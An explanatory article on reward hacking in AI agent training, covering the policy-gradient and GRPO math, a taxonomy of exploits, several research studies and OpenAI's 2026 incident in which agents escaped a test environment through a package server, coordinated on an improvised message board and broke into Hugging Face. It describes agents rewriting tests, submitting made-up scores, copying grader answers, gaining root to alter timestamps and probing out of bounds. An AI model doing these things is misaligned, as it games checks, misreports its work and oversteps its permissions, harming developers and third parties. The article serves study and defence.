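# Rewarded exploits in AI agent training: how shortcuts become habits and how reviewers find them afterwards

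## What it means for an agent to exploit its training environment

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, repeating these steps until it finishes or runs out of time. After the model has learned from text, developers train it as an agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits work that a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. But the check only approximates what the developer wants, and an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the intended work. Earning reward in a way that the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

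The behaviour is common in current models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted a task's setup instead of solving the task. A year later, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model the institute had examined for cheating had attempted it. Both reports concern tests, where successful cheating makes the results unreliable. In training, it also changes the model, because the reward makes the behaviour more likely next time.

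### One training step, from task to update

In an invented task, a small software library miscalculates dates in leap years, and the agent has to repair it so that the library's tests pass. *ClawLoop* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, breaks such a task into five parts: the prompt, the starting state of the workspace (its files, environment variables and installed tools), the actions open to the agent, a function that determines how each action changes the workspace, and a verifier. The verifier is a function V: S → {0,1}, where S is the set of all possible workspace states, and it returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not. It is also called the grader, the program or model that sets the reward for each attempt. The environment consists of the task, files, tools, network and grader.

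The agent then makes one attempt at the task, called a rollout. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, describes the process. One component fetches the model's next piece of text. Another finds any tool call in that text, such as a command to open the library's date module, runs it in a sandbox (here a small virtual machine) and returns the output to the model. The two alternate until a stop condition ends the rollout. A reward service, which may be a fixed rule or another language model, then scores the attempt. For coding tasks, the tests run inside the same virtual machine the agent worked in, and the system destroys the machine afterwards. This leaves only what the developer has stored, namely system logs and a transcript of the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer.

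The update comes last. In the system behind *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), some processes run the agents and compute the rewards, while a separate trainer changes the model. The trainer never executes a tool. It receives the text and reward of each rollout, along with some data about probabilities. It then compares several rollouts of the same task and makes the text of those with higher rewards more probable. In the simplest formula in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), one final reward weights everything the model wrote, so every step in a rollout shares the credit.

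### Four things an agent can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which the algorithm optimises, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very demanding, because across all policies (rules for choosing actions, including random ones) it can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant. Training reaches only some of these policies, so the result does not predict that a particular grader will fail.

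Reviewers of real training runs seldom have a true reward function for comparison, so they have to rely on the task's purpose. In one incident, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident defines reward hacking by the task's purpose, as reaching an outcome that earns reward without completing the task in the way the test was meant to measure.

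It helps to sort exploits by their target, because different targets need different repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases from across machine learning, separates flawed rewards, which need a new scoring rule, from loose environments, which need their bugs fixed or their limits enforced. For agents, four categories are more useful. The leap-year examples that follow are all invented.

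An agent may exploit the grader. For example, an agent asked to fix a library's leap-year calculation might rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the library returns, or leave the calculation broken and add correct answers for only the dates in the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a real case in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to take a dataset through five steps, train a predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file.

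The agent may instead get hold of an answer. For example, it finds a later, corrected release of the library in the project's version history and copies the date module from it. Here the developer left the answer within reach, but an agent can also break into the place where the grader keeps it. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In CAISI's logs, they found models that looked up or installed newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

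An agent can also exploit software flaws and excess permissions inside the environment. For example, an agent that is supposed to work as an ordinary user might discover that a maintenance program runs with administrator rights. If it uses that program to set the machine's clock to a year without a 29 February, tests that depend on today's date will pass.

The remaining target is shared infrastructure outside the environment. Suppose thousands of rollouts download software packages from one internal server, using a shared login that allows both reading and writing. An agent stuck on leap years leaves a file there asking for a working patch, and an agent in another rollout supplies it. OpenAI's agents used a package server in much this way in 2026. Searching such infrastructure for something that might help is out-of-bounds probing. An agent may do this when a task is impossible, meaning that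 no agent can complete it as intended because of its design or because a tool or file is missing. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

These kinds overlap. For example, an agent that breaks into a protected folder to copy the answer has both exploited a flaw and stolen a solution. Thaman uses a finer list of six categories, recording every category that a run triggers and then picking a main one by a fixed order of precedence. An environment exploit is any reward hack that relies on a software flaw, an excess permission or an unintended channel in or around the environment. This includes the exploits involving the clock and the package server and many thefts of answers, but not code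 written to fit the visible tests.

### Why the reward comes out the same

The leap-year tests pass after each of the invented attempts, as they do after an honest repair. The resulting workspaces differ, since one has an altered test file and another has the wrong date. The grader still returns 1 every time because it checks only the test results, not the agent's actions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, lists rewarding only the final state as one cause of hacking in long tasks, because it leaves the steps in between unconstrained.

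A stricter check of the end state catches some exploits and misses others. Thaman's grader ran outside the agent's sandbox and recomputed the expected results on hidden data, which exposed the made-up accuracy scores but could not expose a correct answer that the agent had copied. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for matching records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model listed the task folder, found a file of ready-made answers that belonged to the grader, and copied them in two calls. The answers were right, so recomputation confirmed them, and only the record of which files the agent had read revealed the copying. Thaman therefore scores correctness and integrity separately, and this run passed on correctness and failed on integrity. A training run that rewarded correctness alone would have given the copied answers full reward. When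 the grader's folder was removed from the environment, the same agent solved the task honestly.

Catching an agent that cheats may do little to discourage cheating if the only penalty is a failing grade. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring in OpenAI's July 2026 test. They concluded that an agent unable to answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian retelling of a Fortune article. Such an agent could not lower its score by trying to cheat.

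### From a boat race to agents with shells

The best-known early case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's own score as the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awarded points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress around the course. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them again and again. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that a slightly different course layout would probably have prevented this, so inspecting the reward function alone would not have been enough to foresee the problem.

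The boat could steer, and its actions affected nothing outside the game. A present-day agent has a shell, where it can run any command its account allows. The environments in OpenAI's report also offered Python, a browser and package installation, and many rollouts shared one credential for the package server. The possible routes to the reward now include anything that software on a connected machine can do, and some involve other people's machines. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, likewise says that an agent that can write and execute code has many more unintended solutions to a test available to it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) anticipated the problem with the example of a traffic-optimisation system whose designers assume, probably without saying so, that the traffic-routing software has no security holes.

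Exploits are also harder to notice now. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see what had gone wrong. According to Financiarul, companies now run tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises at once and rely on other models to monitor them.

### Ingenuity and exploitation

Developers cannot simply train agents to avoid unexpected solutions, because they often want them. Krakovna and colleagues compare two examples. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished expert players and proved pivotal in the game. In a stacking experiment, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of placing it on the blue one. Both solutions were surprising and scored well. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish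 them. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with its agents, since hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be desired behaviour.

The same act can be an exploit in one task and legitimate in another. For example, an agent that has to produce a sales report might find a script in the company's files that already computes most of it. Reusing the script would be sensible in an office, but it would defeat the purpose of a task meant to teach the agent to write such scripts. A reviewer therefore has to look at the task as well as the action, and can settle most cases with three questions.

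AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. This definition works well even for tasks that require breaking in, such as AISI's cyber tests, where the agent must hack but only within a stated scope. NIST declines to limit cheating to breaches of explicit instructions, because an unintended solution spoils a measurement whether or not anyone thought to forbid it.

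An agent can stay within scope and still skip the work that the task was meant to require. Hamin and Edelman centre their definition on this gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. One of CAISI's test sets asks agents to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic attack, and the grader accepted it. The server was a legitimate target, so checking scope alone would miss the exploit. Successes of this kind made up at least 4.8 per cent of the logs.

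The last question is whether the agent touched systems outside the task. This is a separate question because an agent can do all the intended work and still, for instance, use a neighbouring machine's computing power to finish sooner. The result would still be a fair measure of skill, but using the other machine would be an intrusion, and rewarding it would teach the agent to intrude again.

Whether a behavior counts as an exploit doesn't depend on the model's intent. AISI applies its label without implying an intent to deceive, and NIST considers the evaluator's intent instead. A grader that checks only the end state gives the same reward whether the model's reasoning treats the shortcut as cheating or as good practice.

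Some cases are still hard to classify. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged and found three borderline false alarms, in which the agent had listed a directory but made no use of the grader's files. Whether that is ordinary exploration or the start of an exploit depends on what the designers had told the agent about those files and how much exploration the task required. If developers write down before training which approaches a task allows and what work it is meant to exercise, reviewers can later judge runs against that record. Otherwise, reviewers have to guess the task's purpose from the prompt and the tests.

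## How reward for completion makes a rare exploit common

A reward changes nothing in a model until the trainer turns it into an update. For language-model agents the usual update is a policy gradient, in which the policy is simply the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to write next. After each rollout, the trainer works out which small change to the model's parameters would make the text of that rollout more probable. It makes that change if the rollout scored better than expected, and the opposite change if it scored worse. In symbols:

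Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is everything the model wrote during the rollout, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes y given x. The gradient ∇θ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the log of this probability fastest. The advantage A measures how far the reward is above or below expectation, so it sets the direction and size of the step. *C-GRPO* (2026), which describes one version of the method, averages this term over a batch of rollouts, following REINFORCE, an algorithm Williams published in 1992.

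The grader's verdict enters the formula only through A, so an exploit that earns the same reward as an honest solution gets the same weight in the update.

### Scoring each rollout against its group

The trainer still needs an expectation to compare the reward with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *ReMaRL* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024), takes it from the model's other attempts at the same task. The trainer samples a group of rollouts, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

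A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has 16 rollouts and the grader returns 0 or 1. If one rollout passes, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The lone success gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If eight rollouts pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. The standard deviations here are computed by dividing by 16, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026). Dividing by 15, which is also common, would lower the lone success's advantage from 3.87 to 3.75.

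| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

An impossible task normally sits in the top row. Every attempt fails, so every advantage is zero and the task wastes computing time without changing the model. If one rollout then finds a way to make the grader return 1, that success can only be an exploit, and it gets the largest advantage that any rollout in such a group can have. On a solvable task where eight other rollouts succeeded honestly, the same exploit would be one of nine successes, each with an advantage of 0.88, and the update would reinforce the honest solutions too.

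The 3.87 is the weight of a single rollout, and eight successes still have more total weight than one. The weight of a rare success also depends on the variant of the method. *C-GRPO* subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With this variant, a success that is alone in its group counts about 1.9 times as much as each success in a group with eight, if both groups are in the same batch. Under the standard formula, it counts 3.9 times as much.

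### Why the probing earns credit too

The log probability in the formula is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote. The trainer multiplies this sum by one advantage, so every step shares the credit. *ReMaRL* notes that this is also true of GRPO.

The agent that passed the leap-year tests by changing the machine's clock might first have tried an honest repair and failed. It might then have listed every folder it could reach, checked which programs ran with administrator rights, and found the maintenance program that let it set the date. Only the last few commands produced the pass, but if this was the group's only success, the failed repair, the folder listing and the permission checks also get an advantage of 3.87.

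Other rollouts may have probed and found nothing. Their negative advantages count against probing but seldom outweigh the success. If five of the 16 rollouts probed and one of them found the exploit, the advantages are 3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each of the other four, for a total of 2.84. With one success in the group, the total stays positive unless all 16 rollouts probed. A model can therefore become more likely to search its surroundings in general, including on tasks with nothing to find.

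Credit is shared in the same way when several agents work together on a task. *Dr. MAS* describes a setup in which the advantage goes to every agent output that contributed to the result. An agent that did only honest work would then get credit for another agent's exploit.

### How fast the exploit overtakes honest work

A simplified update shows how these pushes add up. Suppose an agent has two approaches to a kind of task, an exploit and honest work. Each update multiplies the probability of each approach by exp(ηq), where q is its average reward and η is a step size, and then rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling doesn't change their ratio, so each update multiplies the odds of the exploit against honest work by exp(η(q_e − q_h)), where q_e and q_h are the average rewards for the exploit and honest work.

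Suppose the exploit works nine times in ten, honest work succeeds one time in ten, and η is 0.5. Each update then multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.4), or about 1.49. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, the exploit would match honest work in frequency after ln(999)/0.4 ≈ 17.3 updates, so it becomes more common at the eighteenth. It is hard to notice for more than half of that time, accounting for 0.7 per cent of attempts after five updates and 5 per cent after ten. Its share then rises to 29 per cent after fifteen and 57 per cent after eighteen.

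If the exploit were ten times rarer at the start, it would take only six more updates to become common. Raising the honest success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would delay it more, to 35 updates. If honest work earned as much as the exploit, the odds would never change.

The simplification leaves out a good deal:

- It works with exact averages, whereas a real trainer sees only the rollouts it has sampled, and most groups of 16 will contain no example of a one-in-a-thousand exploit.
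- Its success rates are fixed, although honest skill usually improves during training.
- It treats one kind of task in isolation, although an update on one task also changes behaviour on others.
- It has none of GRPO's brakes. GRPO limits how much a large shift in probability can count in an update, and it can add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

The step size is also arbitrary, so the figure of 18 says nothing about how many steps a real run would take.

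A more exact analysis still finds amplification. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a formula for how the policy changes from one round of GRPO to the next when rewards are 0 or 1. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above the reference model's. Success here means a reward of 1, so the result covers exploits that pass the grader as well as honest solutions.

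In real runs, however, the exploit rate may not rise smoothly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on coding problems whose tests they could rewrite. The models first tried one kind of rewrite, went back to solving the problems honestly, and then switched to a simpler rewrite that always passed, which they used for most of the remaining training. Anyone who had checked only the middle phase would have thought the models had stopped rewriting tests.

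*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement-learning runs, tests how a behavior's starting frequency affects how quickly training makes it common. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly added reward whenever a story contained a chosen word, with a separate experiment for each word.

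| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Above roughly 1 per cent, each doubling of the starting frequency shortened the wait by three to five steps, which matches the logarithmic pattern the simplified update predicts. Below 1 per cent the results are uneven. The waits for "ocean" and "copper" hardly differed, while "Tuesday" took much longer and had reached 47.7 per cent when the run ended at step 100. The starting frequencies of these three words are consistent with one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples, so they may be rough estimates. A planted word is also much simpler than a software exploit, since the model only has to write it once and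 it always works.

### Discovery comes first

Training can directly reinforce an exploit only if it occurs in a rollout and earns a reward. If each rollout has a probability p of containing the exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is 1.6 per cent in a group of 16 rollouts and 23 per cent in a batch of 256, and the exploit is almost certain to appear within a hundred such batches. If p is one in a million, the chance over the same hundred batches is only 2.5 per cent.

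The number of rollouts is therefore a risk factor in itself. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on coding problems with known loopholes and found that sampling more rollouts per problem could make hacking take hold earlier. They attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to include a rare exploit, which the update then reinforces.

The probability p depends partly on what the model can do and what it has already learned. An agent that can't write working code won't find an exploit that requires it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three Qwen models hacked a separate set of coding problems more often after fine-tuning on synthetic solutions, and more often again after reinforcement learning. The highest total rate was in a model specialised in code, where it rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

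Information in the prompt also raises p. Some experimenters supply it on purpose to avoid waiting for a chance discovery. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, explains how the test system works, either in the model's instructions or in documents that the model learns from before 500 steps of GRPO. Real tasks can give similar hints by accident, such as through an error message that names a file, or a log that shows where the tests run.

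An agent is more likely to find a rare exploit in a long rollout because it makes more tool calls. If each call has a one-in-10,000 chance of turning up an exploit, a rollout with five calls finds it 0.05 per cent of the time and a rollout with 200 calls about 2 per cent. The agent also reads the result of each call before it makes the next, so it can learn from a failed call how to make a better one. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites earlier research in which feedback of this kind led language models to game their objectives without any change to their parameters. In training, rewarding an exploit found this way would then make the agent more likely to use it early in the next rollout.

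### Qwen3-4B and the replaceable tests

The clearest public demonstration of the whole sequence uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), researchers gave it medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned in passing that a function with a certain name would evaluate the solution. The prompt didn't show the function or tell the model that it could write one. But if the model's answer included a function with that name, that function replaced the real tests. A pass earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5.

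Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09 per cent of attempts. The researchers then ran 200 steps of GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and 256 rollouts per step. At the starting rate, about one such attempt would have occurred every four steps. Within roughly 80 to 100 steps, exploits outnumbered correct solutions in every run they observed. After training, the models passed only their own tests in about 79 per cent of attempts on evaluation problems. Models trained the same way without the loophole stayed near zero, as did the original model, so the exploit came from the combination of loophole and reward.

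In another 14 per cent of attempts, the trained models solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests. The replacement was unnecessary because the solution would have passed the real tests, but training that scores whole rollouts reinforces it along with the correct code. Towards the end of some runs, these mixed answers gave way to exploits without a correct solution, as though the models were unlearning how to solve the problems.

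The researchers used two clearer prompts to check whether the model had only misunderstood the original and thought that writing the tests was part of its job. In the first, they explained that the function raised an error whenever a test failed. In the second, they told the model outright that its own version would overwrite the evaluation. Exploits still appeared within 200 steps under both prompts, but the final rate under the first was much lower, at about 21 per cent. Confusion may explain part of the main result, but each variation had only one run, and repeated runs in this environment vary a lot.

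The starting rate of 0.09 per cent is close to the odds of 1 to 999 in the simplified example, but there the exploit overtook in 18 updates rather than 80 to 100. Even in the same environment, the starting rate does not determine the timing. Deng and colleagues used this loophole for 305 of their runs, with Qwen3-4B and a smaller version of the model. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A model with a higher starting rate sometimes reached onset much later than one with a lower rate. Even with the same starting model, onset changed with the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems, and it varied between repeats of the same recipe.

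### Competition from honest work

The order of the problems matters because honest solutions compete with the exploit for reinforcement. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest rollouts succeed and a newly found exploit has little competition. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a newer paper on the Qwen3-4B environment, reports that including easier problems in training can decrease hacking. The two findings are compatible because easy problems compete with an exploit only while they are still being used in training.

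Prime Intellect varied difficulty more directly. It gave a model short writing tasks with several formal requirements, and combined a visible reward for meeting them with a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When the model had to meet every requirement at once to earn the visible reward, that reward stayed near zero, and half of the outputs contained "silver" after 38 steps. When the model could earn partial credit for seven requirements and keep improving, reaching that share took 77 steps. Very easy tasks gave little protection. In two versions where the model had full marks from the start, it took 47 and 51 steps. The GRPO formula explains both extremes. If all the rollouts in a group do equally well on the real task, whether they all fail or all succeed, the hidden reward alone determines their advantages.

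In one attempt to make the planted word "silver" harder to use, the company forbade words containing the letter "v". This had the opposite effect. The rule also made the visible task much harder, because many ordinary words contain a "v". The visible reward stopped improving, and the model learned to write "silver" anyway.

### IBM's four environments

Replacing a test function is a narrow trick, and the same process also produces exploits that look quite different. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four environments with deliberate loopholes:

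- In the first, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise.
- In the second, a model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success regardless of the truth.
- The third rewarded summaries for sharing words and phrases with a reference text. Capable models raised this overlap while their summaries became less useful to readers.
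- In the last, the model submitted code inside a structured record that also had a field for the score, and it learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

Nearly all of the models developed exploits without being told to cheat. In the style and self-grading environments, the models found the exploit by chance, received a reward and then used it more and more. In the summary environment, overlap earned reward from the first step, so the models didn't have to discover an exploit. IBM's article gives no rates for these results, so it is better evidence of the range of exploits than of how quickly they developed.

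### When a loophole is not enough

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports an informative failure in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits needed only a particular string in a comment, while others were difficult for the best open coding models. Every problem description contained a hint about its exploit, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message. The group then trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

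EleutherAI's models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, whether they had single attempts or repeated attempts with feedback, and across different mixtures of exploits and training settings. In its example run, the gap between the vulnerable grader's reward and a secure grader's grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. This gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from genuine attempts that were wrong but passed weak tests. The models learned to hack faster only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

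A second experiment suggests that the models lacked inclination more than ability. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5 per cent.

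This helps explain why a smaller Qwen 3 model hacked in every observed run of the test-replacement environment. Every problem in that environment had the same loophole, so once the model found it, it kept earning reward for using it on later problems. In EleutherAI's set, each vulnerable grader accepted only one kind of exploit. Reinforcing one exploit would do little to make the other 25 more common unless the model also developed a general habit of looking for weaknesses, which Qwen 3 seems slow to do. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including model size and prompts, and neither isolates the cause.

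In later work, EleutherAI studied the first exploits a model produces by fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and sampling from checkpoints saved along the way. The first checkpoint produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. At an early checkpoint with 56 exploits, 62.5 per cent came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint with 192 exploits, only 16.7 per cent did. The early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the grader. EleutherAI has yet to test whether this pattern holds in reinforcement learning. If it does, an update can start to reinforce an exploit well before the model's reasoning mentions one.

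## What OpenAI found in its own training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and prove it worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of them got out through the server that supplied their software packages, where they also improvised a message board to trade findings. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

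The July runs were tests, which don't change a model, so any reward that explains the behavior in them must have been given in earlier training. Part VIII of OpenAI's technical report covers that training. OpenAI searched the stored reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of training and test rollouts, and found agents that had earned reward by exploiting their training environments. The report describes two cases.

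### Two exploits that earned reward

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without direct access to the original. It could send test inputs to the original and see whether its version produced the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that held the original. This gave it direct access to the library, which it copied exactly into its submission. The grader returned a positive reward, and according to OpenAI, training then reinforced the behaviour.

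The agent briefly questioned what it was doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, quotes its reasoning: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI presents this as a question the agent asked before acting, but the past tense of "exfiltrated" suggests that the agent already had the package and had not yet submitted it. If OpenAI's training method gives every step of a rollout the same credit, it reinforced the quick dismissal of the doubt along with the copying.

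Comparing the submitted code with the original code would have raised suspicion, because an independent rewrite of any substantial length would almost never match the original exactly. More test inputs would not have exposed the copy.

The other agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site. The post's update time had to read noon UTC on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way to set it. After exploring its environment broadly, the agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It used them to give itself root access, got into the relevant process and changed the update time to the required one. This also earned a positive reward.

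A capable agent could presumably have rebuilt the library honestly, so honest successes may have competed with the exploit for reinforcement. In the posting task, by contrast, every attempt that stayed within the interface would have failed, so under a method such as GRPO, the first success through root access would have received the largest possible advantage.

OpenAI does not say which method it used, how many attempts it made at each task or how many succeeded. The two cases therefore show that graders in these runs rewarded exploits, but not how much each reward changed the model.

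### What increased during training

OpenAI reports that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was much simpler than the library and the post described above, which are severe cases. The vast majority of cheating usually consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which an agent can do with ordinary tools and no security flaw.

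OpenAI plots the rate of out-of-bounds probing over part of one training run that contributed to IM1, and the rate rises. According to the blog post, this probing consisted mainly of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided. The post calls it complex cheating, while the technical report discusses it as reaching for unintended tools.

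Many of these acts are only attempts. An agent that inspects its network settings after a failed download may be looking for an ordinary fault, and an agent that searches for evaluation code may find none. The curve measures how often agents looked where they should not have, not how many exploits worked or earned reward. Still, a rise in such searching is what one would expect if training rewarded whole rollouts in which a search had succeeded.

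OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication between agents in one of the runs behind IM1. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with another agent, rose sharply, so the trend depended on how serious a case had to be to count. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training in which agents had an official collaboration tool and working together was useful. It says that in rare cases, agents without the tool learned to collaborate through improvised channels, and that training reinforced this too.

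### Missing tools and impossible tasks

Agents were especially likely to probe when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. On 8 May, for example, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several online documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch outside material. Four days later, an agent in another run lacked a protein database file and left a note on the same server asking other agents for it. That note became the first post on the message board.

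OpenAI did not mean to set impossible tasks. It says that it tries to repair faulty training examples, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A task that was solvable when its designers checked it can also become impossible later because a server is down, and the grader will still reward any result that looks right.

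Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 per cent) remained unsolved by any OpenAI model despite many attempts. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. If that figure counts each task once, agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. They would have discussed at most about 213 tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

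Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, so it has little reason to look for help and less time to find the board. The 93 per cent measures only which tasks brought agents to the board, so it does not show that an agent with an impossible task is more reckless at each step than one with a hard but solvable task.

An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible either. At OpenAI's invitation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They cite the ExploitGym team's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above OpenAI's 198.

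If both figures are right, models had produced accepted answers to between 70 and 160 tasks that nobody can solve as intended. This is possible because OpenAI's version of the grader checked whether the agent had the right flag but not whether it had used the intended flaw. In that case, some of the earlier successes on ExploitGym may themselves have been shortcuts. The paper's estimate may also be too high.

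Agents did not always join the board when they had an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues put the number of participants at about 1,200, out of tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 agents would have had a task from the unsolved set. Even if all the participants came from that group, nearly three-quarters of it would have stayed off the board.

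### Long effort and loose instructions

Some agents joined the board and others did not, probably in part because they differed in how long they could work. OpenAI gave its agents different token budgets for reasoning, some far larger than those in its products. It found that agents with more reasoning effort joined the board at higher rates. According to its blog post, agents using an extremely large amount of effort were the main drivers of the incident.

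Participation could rise with effort for two reasons. Each step may carry a small, fixed chance of stumbling on the board, so a longer run is more likely to find it even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Or failing for a long time may change what an agent will try. OpenAI leans towards the second explanation, since it says that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked. A graph of participation against effort is consistent with both, so to separate them a reviewer would have to compare the rate of probing per step early and late in the same runs.

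The effort result is still better evidence of a cause than the 93 per cent figure, because OpenAI set the effort budgets rather than observing a trait the agents already had. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had assigned those budgets independently of task difficulty and model, but it didn't say whether it had.

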